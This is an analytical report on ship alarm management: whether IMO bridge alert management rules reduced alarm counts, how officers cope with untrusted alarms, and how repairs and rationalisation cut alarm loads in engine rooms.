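Engine control rooms are still outside BAM, but IMO has begun work on a separate standard for alerts there, as Norwegian investigators recommended after the Viking Sky accident. The International Maritime Pilots' Association, IMPA (2026), reports that the sub-committee drafting the standard rejected the current approach to bridge alert management, including the 2010 resolution, as a model and concluded that a better one was needed. IMPA took part in that debate and wants the bridge rules improved, so its short account may emphasise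 the criticism. If IMO later replaces the bridge rules too, the Commission will have to add the new ones to its annex before they bind manufacturers in the EU.

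## Have the rules reduced the number of alarms on bridges?

Nobody has shown that the rules have reduced the number of alarms on bridges. The only detailed counts from bridges known to comply with BAM appear to come from two cruise ships, which Lloyd's Register observed for 34 hours in total. One had far more alarms than ships had before BAM, and the other had about as many or fewer. Lloyd's Register averaged the two to get its headline figure of 197% more alarms at open sea. All of these counts use "alarm" as seafarers do, so they include many alerts that the IMO would call warnings.

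### Alarm rates before BAM

The earlier figures come from the German studies that informed the IMO's rules. Researchers spent an average of 19 hours on each of six ships, noted every alarm by hand and interviewed 13 officers. Motz and colleagues report that the six ships averaged 4.4 alarms an hour at open sea, 11.8 in coastal waters (within ten nautical miles of land or in a marked traffic lane) and 16.2 in confined waters (harbours, anchorages and waters that require a pilot).

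*Investigations into Shipborne Alarm Management* (Motz and Baldauf, 2007) describes two voyages in more detail. On one, a cruise ship with room for about 1,500 people sailed from Mallorca to Malta via Tunis, and observers counted 220 alarms in 26 hours. The rate was 3.2 an hour at open sea, 10.8 near the coast and 26.2 in confined waters, with a peak of 40 in one hour as the ship left its first port. The observers did not collect data for part of the time at open sea.

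The other ship carried containers from Hamburg to Southampton and had 205 alarms. It averaged 21.4 an hour near the coast but only 9.2 in confined waters, because the crew had set the collision alarm limits to zero while leaving Hamburg, which turned those alarms off. So even before BAM, a low count could mean either a quiet voyage or a crew that had turned alarms off.

### Two sister ships with BAM

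Schliemann-Haug looked for two modern ships as alike as possible and chose a pair built in the same yard to the same plans, with the same owner, manager and flag. Both were less than three years old and complied with BAM. DNV's rules required their bridges to allow one officer to navigate unassisted in normal conditions.

His team also recorded the alarms by hand, because many bridge systems did not feed a common log. They recorded an overnight voyage of about 160 nautical miles on each ship in calm weather, from roughly an hour before departure until the engines stopped. They made a third recording on the first ship as it passed through the Strait of Gibraltar.

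| | First ship, Menorca to Mallorca | Second ship, La Palma to Tenerife | First ship, Strait of Gibraltar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time observed | 15 h 49 min | 15 h 42 min | 2 h 41 min |
| Alarms | 352 | 105 | 163 |
| Average per hour | 22 | 7 | 61 |

The Gibraltar rate is not typical. In a 2025 conference paper, Schliemann-Haug and two co-authors say they made this recording "in a hunt for peak alarm rates". But the officers described it as a quiet passage with less traffic than usual, so a busier night might have had a higher rate.

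When the observers asked how many alarms there had been, the officers guessed 50 to 70, or 31% to 43% of the real number. Surveys that ask officers about alarm rates may therefore produce underestimates. The 104 participants in the Rijeka survey reported an average of four alerts an hour in coastal waters. If they underestimated by as much as the officers at Gibraltar, the true rate would be between 9 and 13 an hour, which is close to the coastal average in the German studies. But two officers on one night are a weak basis for correcting a survey, and people may remember a typical watch more accurately than an unusually noisy one.

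### Where the 197% comes from

Schliemann-Haug's team sorted their alarms by the same kinds of water as the German researchers. They left out the Gibraltar recording and averaged the other two:

| Alarms per hour | Open sea | Coastal | Confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| German studies, cruise ship | 3.2 | 10.8 | 26.2 |
| German studies, average of six ships | 4.4 | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| First sister ship | 14.7 | 26.1 | 41.6 |
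| Second sister ship | 4.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Average of the sister ships | 9.5 | 18.3 | 27.9 |

The headline compares the new open-sea average of 9.5 with the old cruise-ship rate of 3.2, an increase of 197%. The same method gives increases of about 70% near the coast and 6% in confined waters.

The average of 9.5 alarms an hour at open sea comes from two sister ships with very different rates, 14.7 on the first and 4.3 on the second. A standard 95% confidence interval for this average would run from below zero to about 76 alarms an hour. The real uncertainty is even larger, because the researchers did not choose the ships at random.

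The old figure is also less reliable than it looks. Schliemann-Haug describes 3.2, 10.8 and 26.2 as averages for three passenger ships, citing a 2008 conference paper, but Motz and Baldauf report the same numbers for the single cruise ship that sailed to Malta. Adding two Baltic ferries would very probably have changed at least one of the rates, so the baseline probably comes from that one voyage, which had gaps in its open-sea data. If so, the 197% is based on comparing two voyages with one.

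The choice of baseline matters a good deal:

| Change in alarms per hour | Open sea | Coastal | Confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister-ship average against the old cruise ship | +197% | +69% | +6% |
| Sister-ship average against the six older ships | +116% | +55% | +72% |
| Second sister ship against the old cruise ship | +34% | −3% | −46% |
| Second sister ship against the six older ships | −2% | −11% | −12% |

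With the six-ship average as the baseline, the increase at open sea falls to 116%, while the increase in confined waters grows from 6% to 72%. The six-ship average covers more voyages, but it mixes cruise, cargo and ferry traffic. It also includes crews who had effectively disabled their collision alarms, so the old rates are lower than the equipment would otherwise have produced.

The trade press reported little of this. The Maritime Executive's *New Digital Systems Bring More "Alarm Fatigue" for Mariners* (2024) reported that bridge alarms on open-ocean passages had become 197% more frequent over two decades, then said that Lloyd's Register had gathered data from 15 ships and 65 officers. The bridge recordings came from two ships, but a reader could easily conclude that the increase was an average across 15.

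### Why identical ships had such different counts

The first ship had more than three times as many alarms as its sister on a voyage of almost the same length. Schliemann-Haug offers three explanations. The first ship left from Mahón, which has a long, narrow entrance, while the other three ports on the two routes are open to the sea. The recordings were about a month apart, and the observers saw slightly less traffic on the second voyage. Finally, the first ship used the ECDIS and radar settings that company policy required, whereas the captain of the second had ordered more relaxed settings.

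The harbour entrance could explain extra alarms in confined waters and perhaps near the coast, but not at open sea, where the first ship still had 3.4 times the alarm rate of the second. Traffic and settings are more plausible explanations there, but the study gives no way to separate their effects.

A breakdown by equipment helps a little to explain the gap of 247 alarms between the two ships. The radar and the ECDIS produced 176 alarms on the first ship and 28 on the second, which accounts for 60% of the gap. The observers could not identify the source of another 74 alarms on the first ship and four on the second. If all of those also came from the radar or the ECDIS, the share would rise to 88%.

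The propulsion control panel raised 59 alarms on the first ship, while the panel and the bow thrusters together raised only four on the second. Relaxed chart and radar settings would not explain this difference. A fault, or a different way of handling the ship in port, might have caused the extra alarms.

The breakdown for the second ship lists no radar alarms. A captain who knows the waters may have chosen sensible limits that no passing ship came close enough to trigger. Or the limits may have been so loose that the radar would have warned too late. Without the settings, the low count is not evidence that the second bridge was safer.

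Splitting the alarms in this way also changes the comparison with the old cruise ship:

| Alarms per hour over the whole recording | Old cruise ship | First sister ship | Second sister ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and ECDIS | 6.1 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| Other known equipment | 2.4 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Source unknown | 0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The second ship had less than a third of the old rate of radar and ECDIS alarms, but almost twice the old rate of alarms from other equipment. Most of those came from the automation system that monitors the ship's machinery. On both new ships, then, equipment other than the radar and ECDIS raised alarms more often than on the old one. This fits Schliemann-Haug's suggestion that ships now carry more technology and more sensors. However, the German researchers concentrated on navigational alarms and may have recorded the others less thoroughly.

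Longer records would even out some of these differences. The cruise-ship captain who complained to Schliemann-Haug about alarm noise reported 2,748 audible navigation alarms in 14 days on a different ship. That averages 8.2 an hour over day and night, between the rates of the two sister ships. The total doesn't separate open water from port, and the letter doesn't indicate whether the bridge complied with BAM.

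### How much could BAM have removed?

The German recordings give a rough idea of what the rules could achieve. On the old cruise ship, a monitor compared the two gyro compasses and raised an alarm when they disagreed. The same alarm appeared on a separate bridge alarm system, and an officer had to acknowledge it in both places. BAM is meant to prevent this kind of duplication. Showing each of the 25 gyro alarms only once would have removed 11% of the ship's 220 alarms. The radar also repeated the 26 ECDIS alarms, and if the observers counted those twice as well, removing both sets of duplicates would have cut the total by 23%.

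On the container ship, the satellite receiver repeatedly lost a correction signal that made its position more accurate. Nearly every loss set off a second alarm at the gyro monitor, and the system sounded again when the signal came back, usually a few seconds later. Limiting each loss to one alert would have removed up to 29 of the 205 alarms, or 14%.

An 11% to 23% reduction in alarms would be worthwhile, but it would be impossible to detect by comparing a handful of voyages, because alarm numbers on two identical ships can differ by a factor of three.

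Most of the other alarms had causes that BAM does not address. Collision and "lost target" alarms made up half the total on the six ships. AIS reports triggered the majority of them, and some of these reports were poor. *Aspects of Technical Reliability of Navigation Systems and Human Element* (Baldauf, Benedict and Motz, 2008) describes measurements from a Baltic ferry that tracked 616 ships. The researchers expected AIS updates every 6 to 10 seconds, but the average interval was 23 seconds, and 18% of the ships sent a wrong heading. In the four-ship encounter that ended in a collision, one ship's reports stopped for 82 seconds, which probably caused a "lost target" alarm, according to the paper. BAM can make such an alarm shorter or easier to acknowledge, but the alarm will still occur if the data stop.

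Motz and colleagues expected newer radar standards, a separate change from BAM, to help with these alarms. The standards let officers choose which AIS ships to include in the collision calculation, so they could exclude a ferry moored behind a headland, for example. The researchers wanted further studies to check whether this would solve the problem. New bridges usually have both BAM and the newer radar, so even if alarm rates had clearly fallen, the radar might be the cause.

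BAM may increase the number of sounds an observer records, because silenced alarms and unanswered warnings sound again. Many alerts also sound both at the central display and at the device that raised them, which Maglić considers one of BAM's main disadvantages. The Lloyd's Register totals do not separate repeats from new alarms, so part of the increase could come from repeated alarms for the same problems.

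Another difference in counting could have the opposite effect. The German researchers recorded radar alarms even on a ferry where both radars were muted throughout the voyage. Schliemann-Haug's observers could not always see the screens during departure and arrival, so they sometimes had to rely on sound alone. If they missed silent alerts, the true increase was larger than they reported.

### Has BAM missed its goals?

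Schliemann-Haug concludes that neither BAM nor the IMO's Code on Alerts and Indicators appears to achieve its stated goals, "not even on sophisticated ships like modern cruise vessels". He suggests this may be because nobody reviews whether each alarm is needed and approval involves no numerical limits on alarm rates.

The goals he has in mind are mostly about attention. The Code says that grouping and combining alerts on the bridge should let the officer concentrate fully on safe navigation, help the officer recognise any situation that needs action, and prevent distraction by alerts that have no direct influence on navigation. The first sister ship plainly fell short of this, with 41.6 alarms an hour in confined waters, where officers have the least attention to spare. Many of its ECDIS alerts indicated only that the ship was approaching a waypoint or crossing a marked area, and officers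 on several ships generally ignored the alerts about marked areas.

At Gibraltar, the officers navigated mainly by looking out of the windows, while most of the alarms came from displays they were hardly using. Schliemann-Haug was rightly pleased to see them look outside, but an alert system that officers have abandoned does not help them recognise danger.

This part of his verdict does not depend on the 197% or on any comparison with older ships, because one compliant ship with an unmanageable alarm load is enough to show that compliance does not guarantee a manageable one. The two sister ships also suggest that settings and circumstances can matter more than compliance, which was the same on both.

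The evidence does not show whether BAM has made bridges better or worse. That would require a comparison with similar ships without BAM, on similar routes and with similar settings. Schliemann-Haug did not look for any because he thought enough research on ships without BAM already existed. But that research covers an earlier generation of ships, with different equipment and mostly in different waters. If ships have gained sensors and systems since then, the first sister ship might have had even more alarms without BAM. The data are equally compatible with BAM having had no effect.

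The other serious objection is that BAM could help officers without reducing the number of alerts. In Maglić's survey, 27% of alerts were alarms, 38% were warnings and 35% were cautions. At four alerts an hour, a four-hour watch would have about four alarms, six warnings and six cautions. On a bridge where everything sounds until someone acknowledges it, all 16 interrupt the officer. Under BAM, the cautions are silent and the warnings make one short sound if the officer answers them promptly, so only the four alarms keep sounding.

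Lloyd's Register broke its counts down by equipment, not by priority, so the counts cannot show whether this happened on the sister ships. Schliemann-Haug gives other reasons to doubt that priorities help. None of the officers he interviewed distinguished between alarms and warnings, even after he had explained the terms, and many complained about how their systems ranked alerts. But officers can benefit from cautions being silent without knowing the term. The complaints also came from the crews of all 15 ships, the oldest of which had been in service for 33 years, and some came from engineers whose alarm systems BAM does not cover. The complaints show that ranking works badly on many ships, which may be an argument for applying BAM more widely.

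Priorities can help only if manufacturers assign them well. Participants in Maglić's survey thought 45% of alarms were over-prioritised, which would be about two of the four alarms in the 16-alert watch. The survey did not compare bridges with and without BAM, so it cannot show whether the IMO's ranking criteria have helped.

### Evaluations since 2024

No later study has repeated the bridge counts. The 2025 conference paper gives the totals for the first ship and for Gibraltar but not for the quieter second ship, and it does not mention the 197% figure. Its new data, more than 40 million logged events, come from engine rooms. The IMO sub-committee that rejected BAM as a model for engine-room alerts judged the design of the rules, and the pilots' association that reported the decision cited no new measurements.

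The German research group came closest to a proper follow-up. According to Schliemann-Haug, it tried to run a similar field study in the early 2020s, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced it to rely on a questionnaire. Only one bridge officer came to the recorded interviews meant to help develop the questionnaire. The group has let Lloyd's Register publish the questionnaires from both rounds of research. In 2024 the group was still waiting for the German transport ministry's permission to release the original alarm data, which would show whether the 3.2 alarms an hour came from one passenger ship or three.

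## What do officers do with alarms they do not trust?

Many officers silence alarms they do not trust, acknowledge them without reading them, or change the equipment so that they no longer sound. The evidence comes from three studies that used interviews, questionnaires and observers on board. The studies agree well about what officers do, but they are weaker evidence of how often they do it, because officers were mostly describing their habits to an accident investigator, an insurer or a classification society. Two of the studies collected their data in 2017 and 2018, before BAM tests became compulsory, so they describe the problem that BAM was supposed to solve. All three use "alarm" loosely, as seafarers do.

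### Investigators on 31 ships

After a series of groundings on ships that navigated by ECDIS, British and Danish accident investigators went aboard ships to study how officers used it. MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) describes interviews with 155 users and observations on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018. The voyages lasted one to four days, according to an interim account by the seafarers' union Nautilus International. Alarms were among the officers' most common complaints, and fewer alarms were among their most common requests.

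DMAIB's full report, *ECDIS Application and Usability*, describes officers who left alarm limits unset, muted alarms where the equipment allowed it, and physically disabled the sounder where it did not. Others left the sound on but accepted each alert without investigating. In a joint statement, DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS*, the heads of the two agencies wrote that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts". They based this judgement on interviews and observation and did not measure the proportion.

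The distraction was worst during pilotage, when a local pilot is on board and the team navigates largely by eye between buoys. The ship's position on the chart is still a useful check then, but alerts increase because hazards are close by on both sides. Officers could in theory keep adjusting the settings to suit the waters, but the investigators rarely saw anyone do so. The menus were complicated, company procedures often prescribed the settings, and some alerts sounded whatever the settings were. Some officers also feared they would be unable to restore the original settings afterwards.

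Officers had similar trouble before departure. An ECDIS can check a planned route for dangers automatically, but the check produced so many alerts that some planners skipped it and inspected the route by eye. The cargo ship CFL Performer grounded off eastern England in 2008 after its crew changed to a route that crossed charted shallows and checked it only by eye.

Some of the ships still officially used paper charts. Officers on these ships navigated mainly by ECDIS anyway and often ignored its safety features, according to the study's summary, which Maritime Cyprus reproduces.

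### Why the safety contour sounds in safe water

Voyage planners complained most often about the safety contour, whatever model of ECDIS they had. Admiralty (2026), the chart brand of the UK Hydrographic Office, calls it the most critical ECDIS setting for avoiding a grounding. The officer enters a depth based on the ship's draught and the clearance needed under the keel. The ECDIS sounds an alarm if the ship's projected path crosses the matching depth line on the chart into water the system treats as unsafe.

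Often the chart has no depth line matching the safety contour an officer sets, because many electronic charts contain only the standard lines from the old paper charts. In an example from *ECDIS safety settings*, a guide for navigators, an officer sets the contour at 6 metres on a chart without a 6-metre line, so the ECDIS uses the next deeper line, which is 10 metres.

Suppose this ship enters port through a channel with a charted depth of 8 metres. That is two metres more than the officer asked for, but the whole channel is on the unsafe side of the 10-metre line, so the alarm sounds as the ship approaches and the display shades the channel the same colour as the mudbanks beside it. Three metres of tide would make the channel 11 metres deep, but the contour would not move, because charted depths are measured from a low-tide level. If the officer sets 5 metres instead and the chart has that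 line, the alarm stops, but the ECDIS will then treat water between 5 and 6 metres deep as safe when it is too shallow for the ship.

A deep channel can set off the alarm too if it is narrow. Suppose a ship is making 10 knots down the middle of a channel 200 metres wide, with shallow water on both sides. If the ECDIS projects the ship's course six minutes ahead, the line is about 1,850 metres long. It will cross the edge of the channel before every bend, and whenever the course is more than about three degrees off the channel's direction. With a projection of one minute, the ship could be up to 18 degrees off before the alarm sounded, but the officer would have only a minute's warning of a real grounding.

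The officer can avoid both problems by using a short projection in the channel and a long one at sea, but has to remember to change it back. The officer also has to understand the settings well, which many officers did not. Some of the planners in the study did not know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth, a separate setting that highlights individual depth figures on the chart.

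### What 65 officers told Lloyd's Register

Schliemann-Haug's team surveyed 65 officers on 15 ships, 60 of them in person and five online. He took most of the questions from a 1990s British survey of 96 operators at 15 power and process plants, so that he could compare the two groups.

| Answer | Bridge officers | Ships' engineers | Plant operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has too many alarms | 61% | 21% | 45% |
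| It gives poor or very poor support in normal operation | 13% | 6% | 9% |
| It gives poor or very poor support during faults or demanding operations | 45% | 24% | 28% |
| They always or often have to accept alarms unread at such times | 39% | 53% | 27% |
| Share of typical alarms that need action | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Share of typical alarms read and quickly forgotten | 32% | 16% | 23% |

The report prints 41% for the plant operators with too many alarms, but its own counts, 41 of 92, give 45%.

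Bridge officers were fairly content with their alarms in normal operations but less so in demanding ones. The number who rated the system very good fell from eight of 31 to one. Engineers accepted alarms without reading them more often than bridge officers did, yet far fewer engineers thought there were too many alarms. Several engineers said they wanted all the information they could get.

Across bridge and engine room, 48% of officers said alarms always or mostly came too fast to take in during a large fault or demanding operation. The figure for plant operators was 60%, even though they were less likely to accept alarms unread. One explanation is that ships' officers have more to do besides answering alarms, so even a slower stream is too much. The surveys' different answer choices could also account for part of the gap.

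Of the 65 officers, 54 said that all or most of their alarms were useful in operating the ship. Other answers help explain how they could say this when so few alarms needed action. Bridge officers said that 18% of their typical alarms made them monitor something closely and another 25% were useful information.

Schliemann-Haug chose ships with good safety records, reasoning that problems found there would probably exist on worse ships too. His sample included no container ships or bulk carriers. His interviewers sometimes challenged officers who seemed complacent, which may have encouraged complaints. Officers on short contracts may also have been reluctant to criticise their employer's ship.

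### Silencing is common at every rank

The Shipowners' Club, a mutual insurer, surveyed seafarers in 2017 and 2018 with the psychology department of Royal Holloway, University of London. Maritime Professional's *Survey* (2019) reports that 89% thought false alarms were a problem and 45% agreed that frequent alarms are often silenced. Third officers, the most junior rank, agreed most often (60%), but 44% of masters and 41% of chief officers also agreed, so inexperience is not the main explanation. Respondents were asked about general practice, so these figures don't measure how many officers silence alarms themselves, and people annoyed by alarms may have been more likely to reply.

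More seriously, 24% never or seldom switched on the bridge watch alarm, which SOLAS requires on a ship under way, because they worried about frequent false alarms. One officer told Schliemann-Haug that the wireless watch alarm on their ship failed seven out of ten tests, so the crew mostly turned it off.

### One captain's fight with the alarms

The cruise-ship captain who complained about loud, unsynchronised chart alarms had tried several other remedies before writing the letter that Schliemann-Haug and his co-authors reprinted in their conference paper. According to the letter, there were 2,748 audible navigation alarms in 14 days, or about 196 a day. Over a longer period, the fire detection system averaged another 61 audible faults, alarms and pre-warnings a day. At those rates, something new sounded on the bridge about every six minutes, day and night.

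The most frequent alarm was for the route corridor, a strip on either side of the planned route. It sounds when the predictor, a line showing where the ship will be a minute or two later, touches the edge of the strip. The captain had to maintain the corridor all the way to the pier. It had to be narrow because a wide one would have included dangers beside the channel, and the software allowed little adjustment to fit the channel's shape. At the arrival rate of one alarm every 10 or 15 seconds, 196 alarms would take only 33 to 49 minutes, so arrivals and departures could account for most of the day's total.

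The captain tried shortening the predictor from 120 seconds to 90, which hardly helped. The manufacturer was shown the rules on loudness but did not solve the problem. Electrical tape over the speaker had once been "about the only way" to reduce the noise, but on the newer displays the speaker was deep inside the unit. The captain then cut the number of alarms as far as the settings allowed, and thought that going further might defeat the purpose of the ECDIS.

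This is one side of a dispute, without the manufacturer's reply. But the captain was responsible for more than 6,000 passengers, knew that modifying the equipment was against the rules, and had asked for help first. The letter also admits that the whole bridge team, including the captain, had become more likely to miss an important alarm.

### What the workarounds cost

Officers on other ships had found their own ways to get some quiet:

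| Workaround | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing without acknowledging | Stops the noise at once | On some systems the alarm stays silent if the problem returns |
| Tape over a speaker | Makes every alarm from that display quieter | The officer may not hear an important one from across the bridge |
| Relaxed chart and radar settings | Prevents many alarms | Real dangers trigger a later warning, or none |
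| Sending a lookout to silence panels | Leaves the officer free to navigate | The lookout is not looking out, and perhaps nobody reads the alarm |
| Disconnecting the sounder | Stops all sound from the device | The silence lasts until someone reconnects it |

BAM makes the first workaround much less useful because the sound returns after 30 seconds. An officer who wants lasting quiet has to acknowledge the alarm, and may do so without reading it. One officer told Schliemann-Haug, "you get to a point where you just acknowledge alarms without reading it."

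On one ship, a lookout went round muting alarms during a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. The ship could spare the lookout because it had two lookouts and two officers on the bridge. With only one lookout, the practice would conflict with the look-out rules. On another ship, a tank gauge alarm sometimes sounded for five hours, and the crew had to assign someone to silence it. A few bridge officers suggested, only half joking, that ships should carry an "alarm officer".

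Some bridges have a button that mutes every alarm. Many officers on one ship avoided it because, after pressing it, they could no longer tell where an alarm had come from. They put up with more noise to keep that information, which suggests they still cared about at least some alarms.

### Warnings and alarms sound the same to officers

The officers Schliemann-Haug interviewed did not distinguish between warnings and alarms, which is a problem for a scheme that ranks alerts by priority. Under the IMO's definitions, the ECDIS alerts for approaching a waypoint and crossing a marked area are both warnings. When he asked a chief mate what the area alert contributed to navigation, the mate answered, "Honestly… it brings none," and said that everyone on board had become numb to it.

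Lower-priority alerts can still spare officers noise because they sound for less time. But priorities are also meant to help officers decide what to deal with first, and officers must notice the difference for that to work. On one ECDIS, all the warnings made the same two beeps. Officers said it took two to four weeks to learn to tell its critical alerts from the others by ear. On another ship, the fire alarm sounded the same as the alert for an open door in the hull. In the Shipowners' Club survey, 57% of respondents disagreed that alarms were graded by sound.

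Officers did want alarms ranked by priority. Several said colour coding or distinct tones were the feature they liked best, and one asked for a different sound for each priority. This suggests that ranking alarms is a good idea that manufacturers have often carried out badly. Better sounds would still not answer the chief mate's objection to the area alert, which was that it should not have interrupted anyone. Even when the alert is correctly ranked as a warning, it sounds and an officer has to acknowledge it.

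### Poor discipline or good judgement?

Some of this behaviour breaks the rules. In a flyer on groundings and collisions, MAIB (2023) expressed concern that crews often circumvented both the dedicated night lookout and the watch alarm. Lack of knowledge also contributes. Admiralty (2026) reports that more than 5,000 ECDIS assessments by the insurer NorthStandard since early 2024 found safety settings that did not always match the charted depths. *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 seafarers, found that respondents were concerned about insufficient training and inconsistent use of the safety contour.

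The main reason to think these officers are using good judgement is that their distrust is selective. Those in the British and Danish study trusted the position on the ECDIS because it was nearly always right, but ignored the alarms on the same screen because they were so often irrelevant. Careless officers would have little reason to make that distinction. DMAIB and its British counterpart placed considerable blame on the design, concluding that developers had automated many of these alerts because the technology allowed it, without fully testing the effects in settings such as pilotage.

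Obeying company policy on alarm settings would not always have made a bridge run better. Of the two sister ships with BAM, the one that followed the policy was noisier, although traffic may have contributed. Schliemann-Haug thinks that managers ashore tend not to check whether the settings they impose work in practice. SOLAS protects a master's right to make decisions he or she considers necessary for safety, but it is debatable whether that right covers a particular alarm setting.

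Good judgement is the better explanation when officers disable or ignore alarms in a channel, where several people are watching the water and the alarms add little. It does not justify leaving the alarms off afterwards. On a coastal passage at night, one officer may be navigating alone, and alarms are less frequent and more likely to matter. The investigators found it hard to understand why anyone would disable or routinely ignore them there. In 2013 the officer on the cargo ship Dart fell asleep off Norway, and the ship left its planned route and grounded. Its audible ECDIS alarm was not working.

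An officer may also need an alarm that someone else has disabled. When the bulk carrier CSL Thames grounded in the Sound of Mull, Scotland, in 2011, its ECDIS showed a visual alert but made no sound because someone had disconnected the audible alarm. According to West P&I's *The use of ECDIS alarms*, the master and deck officers did not know that the alarm should have sounded.

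## What reduces alarm load in practice?

The largest documented reductions on ships came from repairing the faults that kept setting off alarms. A Lloyd's Register study published in January 2026 reports these reductions, using data mainly from machinery that covers 11 ships, more than 2,000 days and more than 40 million alarm-related events. One badly fitted valve can cause thousands of engine-room alarms, but repairs will not stop an ECDIS from warning of shallow water beside a channel, so reducing alarms on the bridge depends more on changing the alarms themselves.

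### Forty million events

Schliemann-Haug and his colleagues collected logs from each ship's machinery automation system and compared them with the process-plant benchmarks in IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191. His 2025 conference paper gives the logging period as 2,000 hours, but one ship's figures alone cover a full year, so the 2,000 days in the later report must be right. Many of the 40 million events were probably not alarms. If the 2,000 days are the total for all the ships, the events averaged 20,000 a day per ship, but even the noisiest ship averaged only about 2,600 alarms a day.

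Fewer than half of the ships stayed under 30 alarms an hour. One large cruise ship averaged 105, although its engineers had estimated 22. On the five ships that leave their engine rooms unattended at night, alarms disturbed about 63% of rest periods. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) reports that crews thought fewer than 10% of alarms were worth acting on. In the earlier survey, engineers had said 32% of their typical alarms needed action. Both figures can be right if the kinds of alarm that need no action repeat the most.

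The researchers also calculated what percentage of each ship's total came from its ten most frequent alarms. IEC 62682 recommends that these make up no more than 5%.

| Ship | Share from the ten most frequent alarms | Most alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger and car ferry | 90% | 73 |
| Cruise ship (later the pilot ship) | 64% | 2,976 |
| Passenger and car ferry | 54% | 54 |
| Offshore supply vessel | 36% | 52 |
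| Product tanker | 36% | 21 |
| Chemical tanker | 33% | 79 |
| Cruise ship | 30% | 2,401 |
| Passenger and car ferry | 28% | 191 |
| Passenger and car ferry | 27% | 408 |
| Freight ferry | 17% | 282 |
| Cruise ship | 12% | 4,691 |

On average, a ship's ten most frequent alarms make up 39% of its total, which is the basis for Lloyd's Register's statement that dealing with ten alarms could cut the load by nearly 40%. Two ships raise that average considerably, and the median is 33%. The ship with the worst flood, at nearly eight alarms a second, had the least to gain, since removing its ten most frequent alarms would cut its total by only 12%. Frequent alarms tend to come from faults that recur every day, while a flood usually follows one event that disrupts many machines at once. Repairs that greatly reduce the daily total may therefore do little to reduce floods.

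### A week of repairs on a cruise ship

The owners of one cruise ship invited a member of the research team on board for seven days to work through the ship's ten most frequent alarms with the engineers. They dealt with six that week, and the owners dealt with the other four later.

Some of the causes were simple, such as a tank that needed topping up. The most frequent alarm sounded about 300 times a day and concerned the "heartbeat" of the ballast water treatment system, a regular signal that shows a connection is working. Two other alarms came from the hot wells, tanks in the ship's steam plant, and had sounded 27,146 times in six months. The team traced the low-temperature alarms there to two incorrectly mounted valves, which made the automatic controls do the opposite of what they should. Deleting the alarms would have quieted the control room just as much, but the valves would still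 have been mounted incorrectly. Lloyd's Register therefore advises crews to repair the process before they change any alarm settings.

MarineLink reports that the pilot cut total alarms by almost 50% over six months. Schliemann-Haug's paper shows that this figure was calculated, not obtained by counting alarms before and after the repairs. He credits the first six repairs with eliminating 101,925 alarms (21%) and the other four with eliminating 121,600 (27%). The total, 223,525, is almost exactly the number of times the ten alarms had sounded in the preceding six months. The calculation assumes that none of the ten alarms would sound again and that no new faults would trigger others.

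The second assumption is doubtful on this ship. In 2023 its spa pool treatment plant raised 97,215 alarms, and one crew member said operators "take turns sitting and muting them". By the time of the pilot, the spa pool had dropped out of the top ten, and the ballast alarm, previously outside the list, ranked first.

If 101,925 alarms were 21% of the total, the ship had about 485,000 in six months, or 111 an hour. Eliminating the ten worst entirely would still leave about 60 an hour, twice the study's benchmark.

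A second cruise ship could reportedly achieve a 32% reduction in seven days with the same approach. Lloyd's Register sells advice on alarm management, so it has an interest in showing that such programmes work. But it also says that ordinary marine engineering skills are enough and that owners don't need the equipment makers, which does little to promote consultants. Crews do need time and money from management. One ship with a severe alarm problem reportedly had high turnover among its engineers, so some owners may have a commercial reason to pay.

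Repairs of this kind would probably achieve less on a bridge. On the noisier of the two sister ships with BAM, only 24 of the 352 alarms came from the machinery automation system, and most of those were relevant mainly to the engine room.

### Rationalisation

Rationalisation is a review of every alarm in a system. For each alarm, reviewers ask what will happen if nobody responds, what the watchkeeper should do, and whether there is time to do it. If there is nothing for the watchkeeper to do, the signal can go into a log or appear on a display without a sound.

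On Viking Sky, such a review would have given the open refrigerator door a much lower priority than an engine shutdown, or removed the door alarm altogether. It would have kept the low-oil alarm, but the reviewers would have had to write down the minimum safe oil level, which nobody on board knew. The review might therefore have shown well before the storm that this instruction was missing.

The best figures on alarm rationalisation come from industry ashore. Schliemann-Haug cites a three-month comparison of two pairs of similar manufacturing units on one site. The newer units had about 40% more monitored points, but engineers had reviewed all their alarms, while the older units' alarms had received little or no review. In steady operation, the newer units averaged about one alarm every ten minutes, and the older ones had up to seven times as many. The older units also had two to three times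 as many bursts of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, even though they ran steadily throughout the period and the newer ones had a shutdown. The newer units may also have been better built in other ways, so the review may not account for all of the difference.

Reviewers who judge each alarm by how often it has been useful can easily delete the wrong one. By that measure, they would have had no reason to keep the capacitor detector on Queen Mary 2, which had been silent for a long time. That silence should have led someone to test it.

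### Delays and deadbands

An alarm chatters when a reading repeatedly crosses the alarm limit. If an oil tank has a low-level alarm at 3.0 cubic metres, and the ship's rolling makes the reading swing from 3.1 to 2.9 and back every ten seconds, the alarm will sound 360 times an hour.

A deadband sets a separate, higher level at which the alarm clears. If the alarm starts at 3.0 but clears only above 3.3, it sounds once and stays on the screen. A delay prevents the alarm from sounding until the condition has lasted for a set time. With a 15-second delay, this alarm would never sound, because the reading never stays below the limit for that long.

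The delay would be a bad choice for this tank because the brief dips in its reading on Viking Sky were a real sign of danger. A ten-second delay would have removed the very-low-level alarm that sounded five minutes before the first shutdowns, and a one-minute delay would also have removed the morning's four low-level alarms.

The deadband is safer here because the first dip still raises an alarm and the message remains. But if the band is too wide, the message may stay for days and the crew may stop noticing it. A second, more serious drop would then make no new sound unless the tank had a separate alarm at a lower level.

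### Suppressing consequential alarms

When a generator stops, the pumps it powers stop too, and each may raise alarms for low pressure, low flow and loss of power. An alarm system can suppress these and show only the power failure, much as BAM is meant to produce one alert per situation. The Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology (IMarEST, 2026) lists inadequate suppression rules among the causes of engine-room alarm problems.

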